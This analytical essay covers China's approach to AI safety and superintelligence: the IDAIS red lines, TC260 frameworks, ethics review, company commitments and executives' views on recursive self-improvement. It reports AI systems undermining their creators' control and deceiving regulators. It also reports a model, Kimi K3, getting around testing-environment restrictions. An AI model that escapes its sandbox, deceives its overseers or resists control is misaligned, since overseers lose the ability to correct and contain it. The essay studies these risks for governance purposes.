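
### Bletchley and the scientists' red lines

Britain told the Council that it would hold a global summit on AI safety that autumn. At the summit in November 2023, China and the United States both signed the Bletchley Declaration. The signatories agreed that AI should be safe, "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible", and that countries can best deal with many of its risks through international cooperation. The declaration mattered mainly because China had joined an American and European discussion of frontier AI, four months after its ambassador had complained of exclusive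 clubs.

A smaller group of scientists had met shortly before the summit at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, for the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, convened the meeting with Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang. According to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, the participants warned that "uncontrolled frontier AI development" could pose unacceptable risks to humanity.

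The second dialogue, in Beijing in March 2024, produced the most specific limits. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five things that no AI system should do or be able to do:

- copy or improve itself, or create systems of similar or greater ability, without explicit human approval and assistance
- take actions that unduly increase its power and influence
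- substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons
- carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross any of the other lines

The other four rules depend on the rule on deception, because regulators cannot enforce a limit if a system can hide its violations. The rules on copying, cyberattacks and deception concern what a system is able to do, so an evaluator could in principle test for those abilities before release. The rule on power concerns behavior, and its key word, "unduly", is undefined.

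The Beijing statement does not forbid superintelligence. Its first rule allows an AI to help create a more capable successor as long as people approve and assist, so a laboratory could pursue recursive self-improvement without breaking the rule. The rule is a strong safeguard only if the people approving the work understand it.

The participants also proposed ways to enforce the lines. Governments would immediately register models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability. The burden would be on developers to show that their systems will not cross a line. Countries would gain access to global markets only if an international audit found that their domestic rules met a common standard. The participants also asked developers and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

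According to the organisers' page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, the Chinese signatories in Beijing included the scientists Yao, Huang and Zeng and the policy figures Xue Lan and Fu Ying. Zhang Peng, chief executive of the AI company Zhipu, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, which owns TikTok, also signed. The scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials, who, the organisers wrote, "expressed enthusiasm". That is weak evidence of official agreement, because the organisers had reason to report a warm reception and the officials made no public commitment. The company leaders' signatures are more notable, because a rule that puts the burden of proof on developers would be costly for their own firms.

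The *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, from the third IDAIS dialogue in Venice in September 2024, said developers should have to prove to national authorities that their systems are safe. It also proposed agreements on emergency preparedness and more research on verifying the safety claims of developers and states. Chinese officials were also starting to write about loss of control, and a national safety framework mentioned it that month.

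The dialogues continued after 2024. In Shanghai in July 2025, participants stated that some AI systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' attempts to control them. Only 16 months earlier, they had drawn a line against consistent deception. They now asked for red lines that countries could verify and an international body to coordinate standards. A fifth dialogue produced a declaration on cyber and biological misuse. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*, it also warns of further dangers, including loss of control.

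### Zhou Bowen's 45-degree line

Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, tried to express the right relation between safety and capability as a line on a graph. *Towards AI-45° Law* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2024), which he co-authored, sets out the idea. It describes current AI as "crippled" because capability has grown much faster than safety. Developers mostly add protections after they have built a model and found its weaknesses, and each protection tends to work against only one kind of threat.

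The graph has capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical axis. Under the "AI-45° Law", the two should improve at the same rate, which gives a line rising at 45 degrees. The co-authors allow some deviation. Systems far below the line are powerful but unsafe, and the paper places the Beijing red lines in that area. A "yellow line" of early-warning thresholds comes before it. Models would need only basic testing until they exceed these thresholds, and stricter safeguards after that.

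The main problem is that the paper gives no unit or scale for either axis. The angle of a line on a graph depends on the units, so without them nobody can tell whether a developer is following the law. If a laboratory scored both capability and safety from 0 to 100 and the two rose equally, the line would be at 45 degrees. If it scored safety from 0 to 10 instead, the same progress would appear at about 6 degrees. Choosing a unit of safety is also hard. The share of known attacks that a model resists, for example, can't rise above 100%, and it is weak evidence of how the model would handle attacks that nobody has tried.

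Even with agreed units for safety and capability, improving both at the same rate would leave the gap between them unchanged. A developer that starts behind on safety would stay behind, and Yang and colleagues think the whole field is behind. To catch up, safety would have to improve faster than capability for a time, which might mean slowing capability down. The Beijing demand that a third of research budgets go to safety is easier to check because spending can be counted, but it measures effort rather than safety.

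*What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* notes that Zhou introduced the idea soon after METR, an American group that tests AI models, published a similar graph. METR plotted protective measures against *dangerous* capabilities, a narrower comparison than Zhou's, since a model can get better at translation without needing stronger protection.

The paper's practical proposal is a three-layer "Causal Ladder of Trustworthy AGI", modeled on computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causation. Pearl's ladder runs from noticing patterns, to predicting the effect of an action, to asking what would have happened under different circumstances.

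The lowest layer is approximate alignment. Developers train a model on examples of good answers and try to remove the influence of harmful or private data. The middle, "intervenable" layer lets people or other AI systems inspect and correct a model. It includes training on human feedback and research into a model's inner workings. In the top, "reflectable" layer, a system examines its own reasoning, predicts the consequences of its actions and evaluates whether a different choice would have been better. Yang and colleagues put OpenAI's o1, then a new reasoning model, at a basic stage of this layer. They expect developers to depend on this layer more as systems become autonomous and work with one another.

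The essay on Chinese scientists' views questions how the ladder sorts its entries into layers. For example, removing data and training on feedback are in different layers, although both often adjust a model in similar ways. Other entries, such as methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, are research goals rather than finished tools. The essay concludes that the ladder identifies useful research areas but is not a detailed plan for safe AGI.

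The top layer also depends on the system's own judgement. Reflection might help a model with good aims correct its mistakes, but it could also help a model with bad aims pursue those aims more carefully. Such a model could also hide its aims, as participants in the Shanghai dialogue warned in 2025. The ladder therefore needs outside checks most at the stage where self-reflection is expected to matter more.

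Zhou has since argued that developers should "make safe AI" instead of making AI safe afterwards. His laboratory's main example is a model called SafeWork-R1. The same essay finds no obvious fundamental difference between SafeWork-R1's training and the standard methods for frontier models.

### Huang Tiejun's spear and shield

Huang supported the pause letter but did not come to favour slowing down in general. In a mid-2025 interview he still gave the letter credit, and even claimed it was why OpenAI had not yet released GPT-5. This claim is implausible, because OpenAI had released several other major models in the meantime, including o1. In the same interview he said that the right response to risk was to speed up defences. He argued that people should build stronger shields rather than blunt a spear because they fear it is too sharp.

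The two positions are compatible if the purpose of a pause is to build safeguards before developing AI further, which is roughly how the letter proposed using the six months. But Huang's later advice no longer includes a delay, so it does not guarantee that the safeguards will be ready in time. He also doubted that they would be. He has called for as much investment in responding to risks as in development, but questioned whether this was realistic.

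The image of a spear and shield suits criminal use of AI better than loss of control. Better cyber defences can protect people from a criminal who uses AI, but in a loss of control, defences would have to work against the AI itself, which may be better than its makers at finding weaknesses in whatever they build. Huang has described AI as learning nearly everything and running thousands of times faster than people. In 2024 he predicted that within 20 years it would be able to do anything humans can do, and asked, "what will be left for us to do?" If he is right about the speed, people would need to have defences in place before such a system exists.

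## Chinese rules on loss of control, from September 2024

None of the main Chinese rules on AI forbids building superintelligence. Since September 2024, regulators have described loss of control in growing detail, but mostly in guidance that carries no penalties. The binding rules apply mainly when a company offers a product to the public, and a system that improves itself could become dangerous before it is released.

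### Three versions of the safety framework

China's first official scenario of AI escaping control appears in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), which lists risks and measures to reduce them. Loss of control comes last among the ethical risks, after discrimination and challenges to the "traditional social order". In the official English text, the danger is that AI will acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and attempt "to seize control from humans". The Chinese original is more tentative, treating this future only as something that cannot be ruled out, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

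A table at the end of the document matches each risk with technical countermeasures. The only one for loss of control is that AI systems in government, critical infrastructure and other sensitive sectors should have emergency controls. Such controls might help if an AI running part of a power grid failed, but they would not affect a model that a laboratory is still training.

TC260 also uses "loss of control" in a second sense, for self-driving or medical systems that fail because of improper use or an outside attack. The term is ambiguous elsewhere too. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no definition of AI loss of control in the Chinese literature. It distinguishes between a thing that stops working according to rules or human wishes and people losing the ability to manage it. A car that brakes for no reason fits only the first description,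 because its owner can still have it towed.

Two other proposals in the 2024 framework would apply during development. One is to register AI systems whose "computing and reasoning capacities have reached a certain threshold" and require safety protection from design through to maintenance. TC260 did not give a number for the threshold. The other is for developers to consider ethics from the start of a project, through measures such as expert evaluations and ethics reviews.

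The second version, from September 2025, added that AI might go through a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence before it acquires resources, copies itself and seeks power. If capability grows slowly, developers can learn about the next model by testing the last one, but after a leap they may learn very little from earlier tests.

TC260 also added a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". According to an expert interpretation on the CAC's website, reported by The Straits Times, the principle should guard against a loss of control that threatens human survival and development. Its publication there suggests that the regulator was comfortable with this language, but an expert's commentary does not create duties for companies.

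According to Sheehan and Singer, an appendix to the framework's second version recommends a human control system at critical stages, so that people keep the final decision. The framework also suggests "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. Sheehan and Singer cite Hong Yanqing of the Beijing Institute of Technology, who considered the discussion of extreme risks one of the most important updates. Hong thought it brought existential risks into policy, including AI-assisted weapons of mass destruction and AI that evolves uncontrollable behaviour.

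These remedies are more relevant to superintelligence than the emergency controls of 2024. But a circuit breaker has to work on a system that has just become much more capable than its designers expected and may have copied itself elsewhere, both of which happen in the framework's own scenario.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* came out on 14 September 2026. Its preface no longer treats self-improvement as purely hypothetical. It says that AI already shows a self-accelerating tendency, in which models optimise their own learning and improve themselves recursively. It also calls for attention and vigilance over whether the speed and direction of the technology will go beyond human foresight and control. This is much closer to the intelligence explosion argument than the 2024 text, which does not mention recursive self-improvement.

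The drafters did not conclude that anyone should slow down. Their statement of principles still calls innovation and development the "first priority" (第一要务), and makes preventing risk the starting point and goal of safety governance. A governance chapter recommends a "flexible, dynamic, and controllable" regulatory sandbox, in which companies try out new technology under supervision. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped draft the framework, said that sandboxes give innovators room to make and correct mistakes, according to *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (央广网, 2026), a report by China National Radio's website. Sandboxes suit products like customer-service chatbots, but they are a poor fit for recursive self-improvement, because a mistake there might be impossible to correct.

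The new version also has a long appendix on managing the risks of AI agents, which carry out tasks rather than only answer questions. Wen Yuheng of the China University of Political Science and Law explained this emphasis in a state television interview, which Hangzhou's news site published as *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (杭州网, 2026). Wen said that earlier technology mostly brought events from the physical world into the virtual one, but what agents do online can now affect the physical world.

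### How guidance can become a requirement

Wen confirmed that the framework is not mandatory, but called it a yardstick (标尺) that regulators can use when supervising companies. A company that ignores it therefore breaks no law, though it may have more trouble with its regulator. *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework*, by the law firm Haynes Boone, also describes the first version as non-binding guidance.

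Technical standards are the main route to legal force. In January 2025, four months after releasing the first framework, TC260 published a draft list of the standards needed to carry it out. By that autumn, standards on labelling AI-generated content had taken effect. Sheehan and Singer compare the framework with voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, but expect China to turn its framework into binding standards much faster.

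Rules on loss of control have developed more slowly. The most promising route to them is a system for grading risks, which TC260 introduced in the second framework. It grades AI systems by how intelligent they are, what people use them for, and how widely they are used. Ten days after the framework's release, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard on grading. If AI systems are graded by intelligence, a regulator could attach conditions to the highest grade, including a ban. But the grading system is still high-level, and the framework leaves each sector's regulators to adapt it. No sector regulator is clearly responsible for a general model that has not yet been put to any use.

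Regulators would also need reliable tests. Li described a system that combines a company's own assessment, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. Wang Zhiwei, an official at a technical centre of the CAC, said that China still lacked routine professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of a model's safeguards, according to China National Radio. All three are easier to test for than a hidden intention to resist control. Sheehan and Singer judged in 2025 that China lagged behind the United States in evaluating frontier risks.

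The yearly updates may also serve a bureaucratic purpose. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that they keep the CAC influential in AI policy, with TC260 providing the technical expertise. This would help explain why a new version appears every September during the CAC's cybersecurity week, although the technology has also changed enough each year to justify an update.

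### Ethics review, emergencies and agents

Ethics review regulates research more closely than the other rules do. Trial measures from the science ministry and nine other departments, which took effect in December 2023, require an organisation to set up a review committee if its AI research touches on ethically sensitive areas. Researchers submit a project before they begin, and the committee can approve it, ask for changes or reject it. Most committees are part of the organisation whose work they review, but they must include outside members.

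For research on a special list, the organisation must also obtain a second opinion from a panel of outside experts, which the local or responsible authority arranges. Three entries concern AI:

- systems that merge people and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health
- algorithms that can mobilise public opinion or steer social attitudes
- highly autonomous decision systems for situations that involve risks to safety or health

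The list does not mention AGI, superintelligence or recursive self-improvement. In August 2025, the industry ministry proposed separate ethics measures for AI, which also include committees and expert re-examination.

The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, has much greater legal weight but is far less specific. Its new article on AI commits the state to support basic research, algorithms, training data and computing infrastructure. It also commits the state to improve ethical norms and strengthen risk monitoring, assessment and safety supervision. These commitments give regulators a legal basis for later rules, but don't specify which systems are too dangerous for developers to build.

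Emergency planning fills part of the gap. China's national emergency plan of 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, so officials have to prepare for them. Chinese emergency law covers prevention and early detection as well as response. In July 2026, specialists at the World AI Conference in Shanghai held a session on how to manage emergencies in which agents escape control. The business news outlet Yicai, in *多份AI安全治理成果在上海集中发布* (2026), reports that the forum released five pieces of work, including norms for grading risks and emergency plans. Such plans are most useful against failures that develop slowly enough for people to respond.

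In May 2026, the CAC and other departments issued guidelines on AI agents that list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, along with data poisoning, manipulated algorithms and system vulnerabilities. Developers must improve their ability to discover, intervene in, block and recover from improper behaviour by an agent, and users should keep the final say over its autonomous decisions. The Straits Times describes the guidelines as the start of more specific rules. They are more specific than the frameworks about what developers should be able to do, but a duty to "improve" an ability is hard to enforce, because a developer can comply and still be unable to stop its agent.

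In August 2026, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around restrictions on what it could reach and do in a testing environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. Chinese developers that rely on similar isolation while studying more capable models have reason to doubt that isolation alone will be enough.

### The association, company promises and the Wuzhen report

The China AI Safety and Development Association has no comparable regulatory role. Its leaders include Xue Lan, Zeng Yi and Andrew Yao, who have all warned about AI more capable than people. MIRI quotes Yao's 2025 prediction that once large models are intelligent enough, "they will deceive people". The association gives scientists with these views a recognised platform and a way to reach foreign institutes. Geopolitechs expects a new world AI organisation promoted by China to replace the association as China's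 main channel for international work on AI safety.

The seventeen companies that signed the December 2024 commitment agreed, among other things, to set up safety teams and to test their models by attacking them. Zhipu had gone further in May 2024, when it joined mainly Western companies in signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Signatories promised to define thresholds for severe risk and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. This is the clearest promise by a Chinese company to stop under some conditions. But it is voluntary, each company chooses its own thresholds, and by late 2025 no leading Chinese company had published a safety policy of this kind.

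Shanghai AI Laboratory did publish a safety policy, written with Concordia AI, in July 2025. It sorts models into three zones: green models need routine monitoring, yellow models need stronger safeguards and controlled deployment, and red models should have their development, deployment or both suspended. The policy turns Zhou Bowen's earlier red and yellow lines into instructions. However, it applies only to this state-backed laboratory, not to the companies that train China's most capable models.

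Speakers at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen in November 2026 showed that companies approach safety differently. Fu Hongyu, who directs AI governance at Alibaba's research institute, called the safety of AI-generated content a prominent problem, including whether it is accurate and fits human values, according to *Science and Technology Daily*'s *让AI走向开放，让治理跟上发展* (2026). Engineers who work on open-weight models were more concerned with what happens after release.

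Liu Dayiheng, who leads work on Alibaba's Qwen language models, listed the extra problems of open models. A developer can repair a closed model at any time but can't recall an open one once it has spread. An open model also lacks the external protections a company can put around its own service, so safety depends on the model itself, and other developers may get around its safeguards. Gao Xi, a research engineer at DeepSeek, responded to the general criticism of open models by saying that closed models carry risks too, but agreed that openness could make those risks larger. Gao said colleagues at DeepSeek were responding by analysing models and limiting some abilities of the open versions, according to Guangming Online's *从“系好安全带”到“以人为本”，2026年乌镇峰会聚焦AI安全* (光明网, 2026).

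Limiting abilities before release is the right kind of remedy for a product that nobody can recall, but it conflicts with a commercial strategy that depends on openness. At the same conference, Alibaba's chairman, Joseph Tsai, said that AI could become widespread only through open source. The third framework addresses part of this conflict. In a longer version of the interview with Wen, which an overseas Chinese news site reposted under the same title, the state television interviewer said that the framework sets out prohibited acts and red lines for downloading and using open-source models (华侨网, 2026). Rules for users do not stop a developer from releasing a dangerous model, and they are hard to enforce against users abroad.

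The conference also produced a report titled *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (前沿人工智能安全与治理2026). The source used here for its recommendations is an AI-generated article on the portal Sina, *前沿AI以后发展成超级智能，真的会反噬人类生存吗？* (2026), which is weak evidence. According to the article, the report recommends that where the consequences would be wide and hard to reverse, developers should test for dangerous capabilities before deployment, set capability thresholds in advance, and keep the means to take over a system, reduce its functions, return to an earlier version or shut it down. The article gives no values for the thresholds. Because the checks come before deployment, a laboratory would be free to train a system that it could not safely release.

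### A worked example: a model that improves its successors

Suppose a Chinese company wants to train a model that will design and train its replacement, which will then do the same. The company plans to use the model in-house at first and sell access to a later version.

If the project counts as ethically sensitive, the company's ethics committee must first review it and could reject it. Outside experts would also review it if it is on the list of high-risk research. The closest entry on that list covers highly autonomous decision systems where safety or health is at risk. The company could argue that this entry does not cover a model that only writes code and runs experiments in a data centre. A cautious committee might disagree, since the project's purpose is to let a machine make decisions that people now make. If the committee accepted the argument, outside experts would not review the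 project, and a committee set up by the company would make the main decision.

The gap in the rules is widest at the training stage. The company must obey ordinary data laws, but none of the instruments described above requires a licence for a large training run or limits the model's capabilities. Under TC260's 2024 proposal to register systems above a threshold, the government would at least have known that the project existed. The third framework's warning about recursive self-improvement describes this project, but it recommends vigilance without requiring the company to do anything.

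Once the model works, the company uses it to help develop the next one. China's 2023 rules on generative AI do not apply, because they exempt systems that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in China. The guidelines on agents are more relevant. They say that the company should be able to detect and block improper behaviour, and that the user should make the final decision, but here the user is the company. A researcher who approved each new model without understanding how it worked would arguably satisfy the wording on final decisions.

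When the company wants to sell access, it must go through the CAC's filing and testing. The CAC can refuse, and this is the state's first clear chance to do so. But a model could pass all the tests and still be good at escaping human control. If the company published the weights instead of selling access, Liu's problem would arise.

The authorities could also step in earlier, but only if they learned of a danger. Chinese regulators have wide informal power over companies, and few executives would defy a direct order to stop. However, the 2024 framework asks service providers to report incidents promptly, and a company that has not yet launched a service may not count as one. The company's own staff would be the most likely to notice a problem, and they might have reasons to continue.

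### Whether existing principles amount to a ban

China arguably already forbids uncontrollable superintelligence by implication. The frameworks require people to keep the final decision, and Xi has demanded that AI remain under human control. If nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, building one would violate both. An official could use this reasoning to try to stop a project, and a company might find it unwise to argue.

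But it is weak as a reading of the rules. The frameworks do not bind companies, and they recommend circuit breakers and better monitoring, which suggests that they were written in the expectation that control is possible. A company that believed it could control its system would see no conflict with the principle. To settle the disagreement in advance, a regulator would need a test of whether a system can be controlled, and a rule that the company must pass it before training.

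The CAC could extend its existing system more easily than most foreign regulators could build a new one. It could add tests for dangerous capabilities to the ones companies must already pass before launch. A rule about training would be a larger step, because it would apply to research that has no users. Such a rule would fit most naturally in a general AI law.

A group led from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published an unofficial model law in 2023, available in English as DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023). It proposed a "negative list" of AI that nobody could develop or provide without a permit. A government with such a list could block self-improving systems by adding them to it and refusing every application, without having to define superintelligence in the law itself.

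Official AI legislation has moved slowly. The State Council included a draft AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it out of the plan for 2025. The Straits Times reports that Sun Xiaobo, the senior foreign ministry official responsible for AI, told a UN meeting in August 2026 that China was accelerating research into broader AI legislation. His statement signals renewed interest but does not commit the government to a date or to any limit on what companies may build.

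## Companies that call superintelligence inevitable, and their doubters, 2025–2026

On 24 September 2025 Eddie Wu, chief executive of the e-commerce and cloud computing company Alibaba, spoke in Hangzhou about the path to superintelligence. NBC News' *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* reports that no established Chinese technology giant had explicitly invoked AGI and ASI before. Large companies had mostly kept quiet about their visions of the future since 2020, when Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, criticised China's regulators and its affiliate Ant's planned stock-market listing collapsed. Afra Wang, in *Alibaba Gets AGI-pilled*, calls Wu's speech a break with that silence.

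Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO* has a full English transcript, in which Wu says that AGI "now appears inevitable" and is only a new beginning. In the slightly more careful Chinese original, which Chan (2026) quotes in *Does China care about AGI?*, Wu says that AGI has become a "certain event" (确定性的事件) in the eyes of the industry. He then makes a bolder forecast of his own, that AI will "certainly" (肯定) go beyond AGI to ASI. He gives no date for either.

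Wu describes three stages. In the first, "learning from humans", models absorbed humanity's digitised knowledge and learned to converse and reason. In the second, "assisting humans", where he places the AI of 2025, systems use tools and write code to pursue goals that people set. In the third, "surpassing humans", AI improves itself.

For the third stage, AI needs raw data from the physical world, because outside fields like mathematics and coding it has mostly learned from people's summaries. Wu's example is a car company that plans next year's model from customer surveys. An AI with all the underlying data about the vehicle could design a far better car. AI must also learn to build its own training infrastructure, optimise its data pipelines and upgrade its own architecture. Wu expects an early form of ASI to emerge after countless cycles of this self-improvement.

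He says AGI would free people from 80% of routine work. He also says ASI would create "super scientists" who could make breakthroughs in medicine, materials, clean energy and interstellar travel.

Wu's third stage is recursive self-improvement, where the basic argument for worry also begins. He mentions "human-defined goals" in the second stage but doesn't explain who would set the goals in the third. He asks how people will coexist with an intelligence beyond their own, answers "We are optimistic about the future", and predicts that each person may one day have the equivalent of 100 AI chips working for them. He doesn't mention loss of control, alignment or safeguards in the speech.

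Alibaba was carrying out a three-year, 380 billion yuan (US$52 billion) plan for AI infrastructure and would spend more after that. Wu expected Alibaba's data centres to use ten times as much energy in 2032 as in 2022. He thought perhaps only five or six cloud platforms in the world would be able to meet the demand for AI.

Alibaba sells cloud computing, so this forecast suits its business. Irene Zhang, an editor of the newsletter ChinaTalk, told NBC News that Wu's vision was "directly based on Alibaba's business model". Jordan Schneider, who introduced Afra's essay in the same newsletter, thought that Wu sounded sincere but that the jump in Alibaba's share price probably explained more. Alibaba's commercial interest makes Wu's confidence weak evidence for the forecast, which has to be judged on the reasons he gives.

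### What "inevitable" can mean

A company that calls superintelligence inevitable may mean that it is technically possible, that commercial pressure will produce it whatever anyone wants, or that building it is right. In the speech, Wu moves between these claims without arguing for each.

Wu bases his case for technical possibility on recent progress. He says that in three years AI went from the level of a high-school student to that of a PhD, and won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This is good evidence that AI can reach human level in subjects where text is plentiful. But Wu also thinks AI will need a different kind of data, which it does not yet have, to surpass people, so the trend he cites does not make the third stage certain.

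Wu cites more than $400 billion of global AI investment in a year as evidence of commercial pressure, and forecasts over $4 trillion in the next five years. Investment has continued since then. Peng (2026) reports in *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* that DeepSeek was raising at least $12 billion in October 2026, with backing from Tencent. Tencent was funding a competitor, since it also develops its own models.

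But China's recent history suggests that its government can override commercial interests. It halted Ant's listing, which would have been the largest ever, and in 2021 it destroyed much of the private tutoring industry almost overnight. If Beijing decided that Chinese companies must not build ASI, investment on Alibaba's scale would not protect them. Commercial pressure is harder to resist across borders, because no government can order foreign companies not to build ASI.

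Wu describes the benefits of ASI but not the risks, and whether building it is right depends on both. Some of the benefits, such as new medicines and materials, might also come from AGI or specialised systems, so they don't by themselves justify building ASI. Someone can accept that ASI is possible and still oppose it, as the supporters of a call for prohibition did a month later. When Alibaba calls ASI inevitable, it also obscures the fact that its own spending helps to bring ASI about.

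### From AGI to self-training models

Other Chinese developers talk more about AGI than about superintelligence. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that "our destination is AGI". Wu considers AGI only a starting point. Zhang Peng of Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) said the company's original goal was to explore what AGI ultimately is, not simply to make money. Yang Zhilin says he named his company Moonshot after the ambition to reach AGI. Chan, who collected these statements, notes that Chinese executives don't give the very short timelines common among American executives.

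Guo Ping, who chairs the supervisory board of the AI chipmaker Huawei, told new graduate employees that the company assumes AI may be the last technological revolution in human society (Zhou, 2026, *Huawei's Big Bets on Becoming Nvidia*). The business goal he drew from this was for Huawei to become like Nvidia, the leading American chip company, in computing.

For a time, Chinese laboratories worked on self-improvement without calling it that. Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, gives two examples:

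- Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, published research in September 2025 on a system that feeds records of agents' work back into training. The laboratory said the system had discovered more than 100 new neural network architectures in two days.
- MiniMax, which its Chinese peers saw as purely commercial, said in February 2026 that AI was generating 80% of its new code.

Neither used the term "recursive self-improvement". Qian does not think they were hiding anything, because automating code and research is useful whatever a company believes about AGI.

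By November 2026 some companies were talking openly about recursive self-improvement. Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea", jacquesthibs reports. *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026) reports that Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, described recursive self-improvement as a critical path to AGI that could transform research but also create new risks for human oversight.

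In 2024, Zhang Peng signed the Beijing red line against AI improving itself without explicit human approval and assistance. Zhipu's plan is hard to reconcile with that commitment. Zhipu could meet the approval condition by having an employee start each training run. The assistance condition is harder to meet, because a model that people assist is not fully training itself.

Tang's view of openness adds to the problem. In July 2026 he argued that AI security comes from openness, not barriers (Popa, 2026, *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI*). Openness lets outside researchers find faults, but if Zhipu released the weights of a model that could train its own successor, anyone with enough computing power could run that training, with or without a person approving the steps.

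### Do Chinese companies believe in superintelligence?

jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese AI companies are "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled". That is, they are convinced that human-level AI is coming but not that something far beyond it will follow. The founders' statements mostly fit this description. So does Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, on the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July. It judged that proposals based on loss of control were unlikely to gain traction in China, and that cooperation against people who would misuse AI for cyber, biological or chemical attacks was more promising. A company that expects AI to level off near human ability has good reason to worry more about misuse than about control.

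Wu is the obvious exception. Li (2025), in *阿里吴泳铭勾勒ASI演进路线 全栈自研卡位全球竞争*, writes that Alibaba's ultimate goal is an ASI that surpasses humans in every respect. Helen Toner of CSET told NBC News that some Chinese researchers and some parts of the government have long been interested in superintelligence as well as AGI.

The Chinese term for AGI (通用人工智能) can also mean "general-purpose AI", and official documents have often used it in that sense. The founders' meaning is clearer because Liang used the English acronym and Wu defined AGI as a system with human-level general cognitive abilities.

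If jacquesthibs is right, the finding is less reassuring than it sounds, because a company can build a model that trains its successors without believing in superintelligence, and nothing about that process makes it stop at human level. A company that believed only in AGI would also be less likely to prepare for superintelligence.

### The case for putting AI to use first

The Chinese government's main AI policy, "AI plus", aims to spread AI through industry and public services and does not directly mention AGI. Gong Ke, who heads a state-linked AI strategy institute, says that getting AI to everyone matters more to China than the grand narrative of AGI. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, likewise wants China to apply AI to practical development problems and leave philosophical questions about superhuman existence to the United States. This approach also has a political attraction, because officials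 want widespread uses of AI that they can monitor and steer, according to VandeHei (2026) in *Inside China's mind on AI*.

Chan gives three reasons for Beijing's preference. Beijing is unsure that current methods can lead to AGI. It sees AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet, and nobody "won" the internet. And Chinese experts doubt that whoever reaches AGI first will keep the lead. Yao Shunyu, who moved from OpenAI to become Tencent's chief AI scientist, argues that Chinese teams can quickly copy a technical approach once someone has proved it works, and sometimes improve on it, as they did with electric cars.

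The strategy of following quickly has worked so far. In late 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese, and they trailed the best closed models by only months. But the strategy assumes that the leader will not pull away. In an intelligence explosion, a lead of a few months could be decisive, so the strategy is safe only if Beijing is right that no explosion is near.

Using AI widely doesn't preclude building more capable AI, and China's Five-Year Plan of March 2026 asks for both. It calls for the country to "explore pathways" towards AGI, and lists this separately from the development of general-purpose models. Qian found that state-backed laboratories interpret "AI plus" creatively to justify research on AGI. Tsinghua CISS's *Beyond the AI race* describes a feedback loop in which wide use and innovation support each other. According to The Wire China, the release in 2026 of Moonshot's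 Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM 5.2 surprised people who had taken the focus on deployment as a lack of interest in frontier AI. A preference for practical uses may slow progress towards superintelligence by diverting money and chips, but it doesn't rule it out.

### Di Dongsheng on the American bet

Di Dongsheng, a political economist at Renmin University who often exchanges views with officials, published a harsher critique, *China's AI Strategy*, in September 2025, the same month as Wu's speech. Di compares American AI companies to Daoists seeking immortality, and writes that they hope a general model will achieve sudden enlightenment and become god-like. He likens Chinese AI to an experienced craftsman who gets steadily better at particular trades, in mines, ports, hospitals and workshops.

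His technical objection is that AI may keep getting closer to the "singularity" without reaching it. He also objects on financial grounds, comparing the boom to the dot-com bubble of the late 1990s. Apart from Nvidia, most well-known AI companies showed little prospect of profit, and he expected the bubble to grow into hysteria and then burst before the end of 2030. It might burst if investors concluded that superintelligence was not coming.

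Di gave no reason why the curve should flatten, or why it should flatten below human level rather than far above it. AI could surpass every human expert without becoming "god-like". He also cited companies that had found AI coding less efficient than programmers working without it, but that evidence was soon outdated. Five months later MiniMax said that AI wrote most of its new code, and by late 2026 AI also wrote most of the new code at the leading American laboratories.

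It is too early to judge the prediction about the bubble, since Di expected more mania before the crash. But a crash would show that investors had paid too much or invested too early, not that superintelligence is impossible. The internet survived the dot-com crash, as Di's own comparison implies. China could also have its own bubble, as Rebecca Arcesati points out in her introduction to the English translation, although its economy can better withstand low profits.

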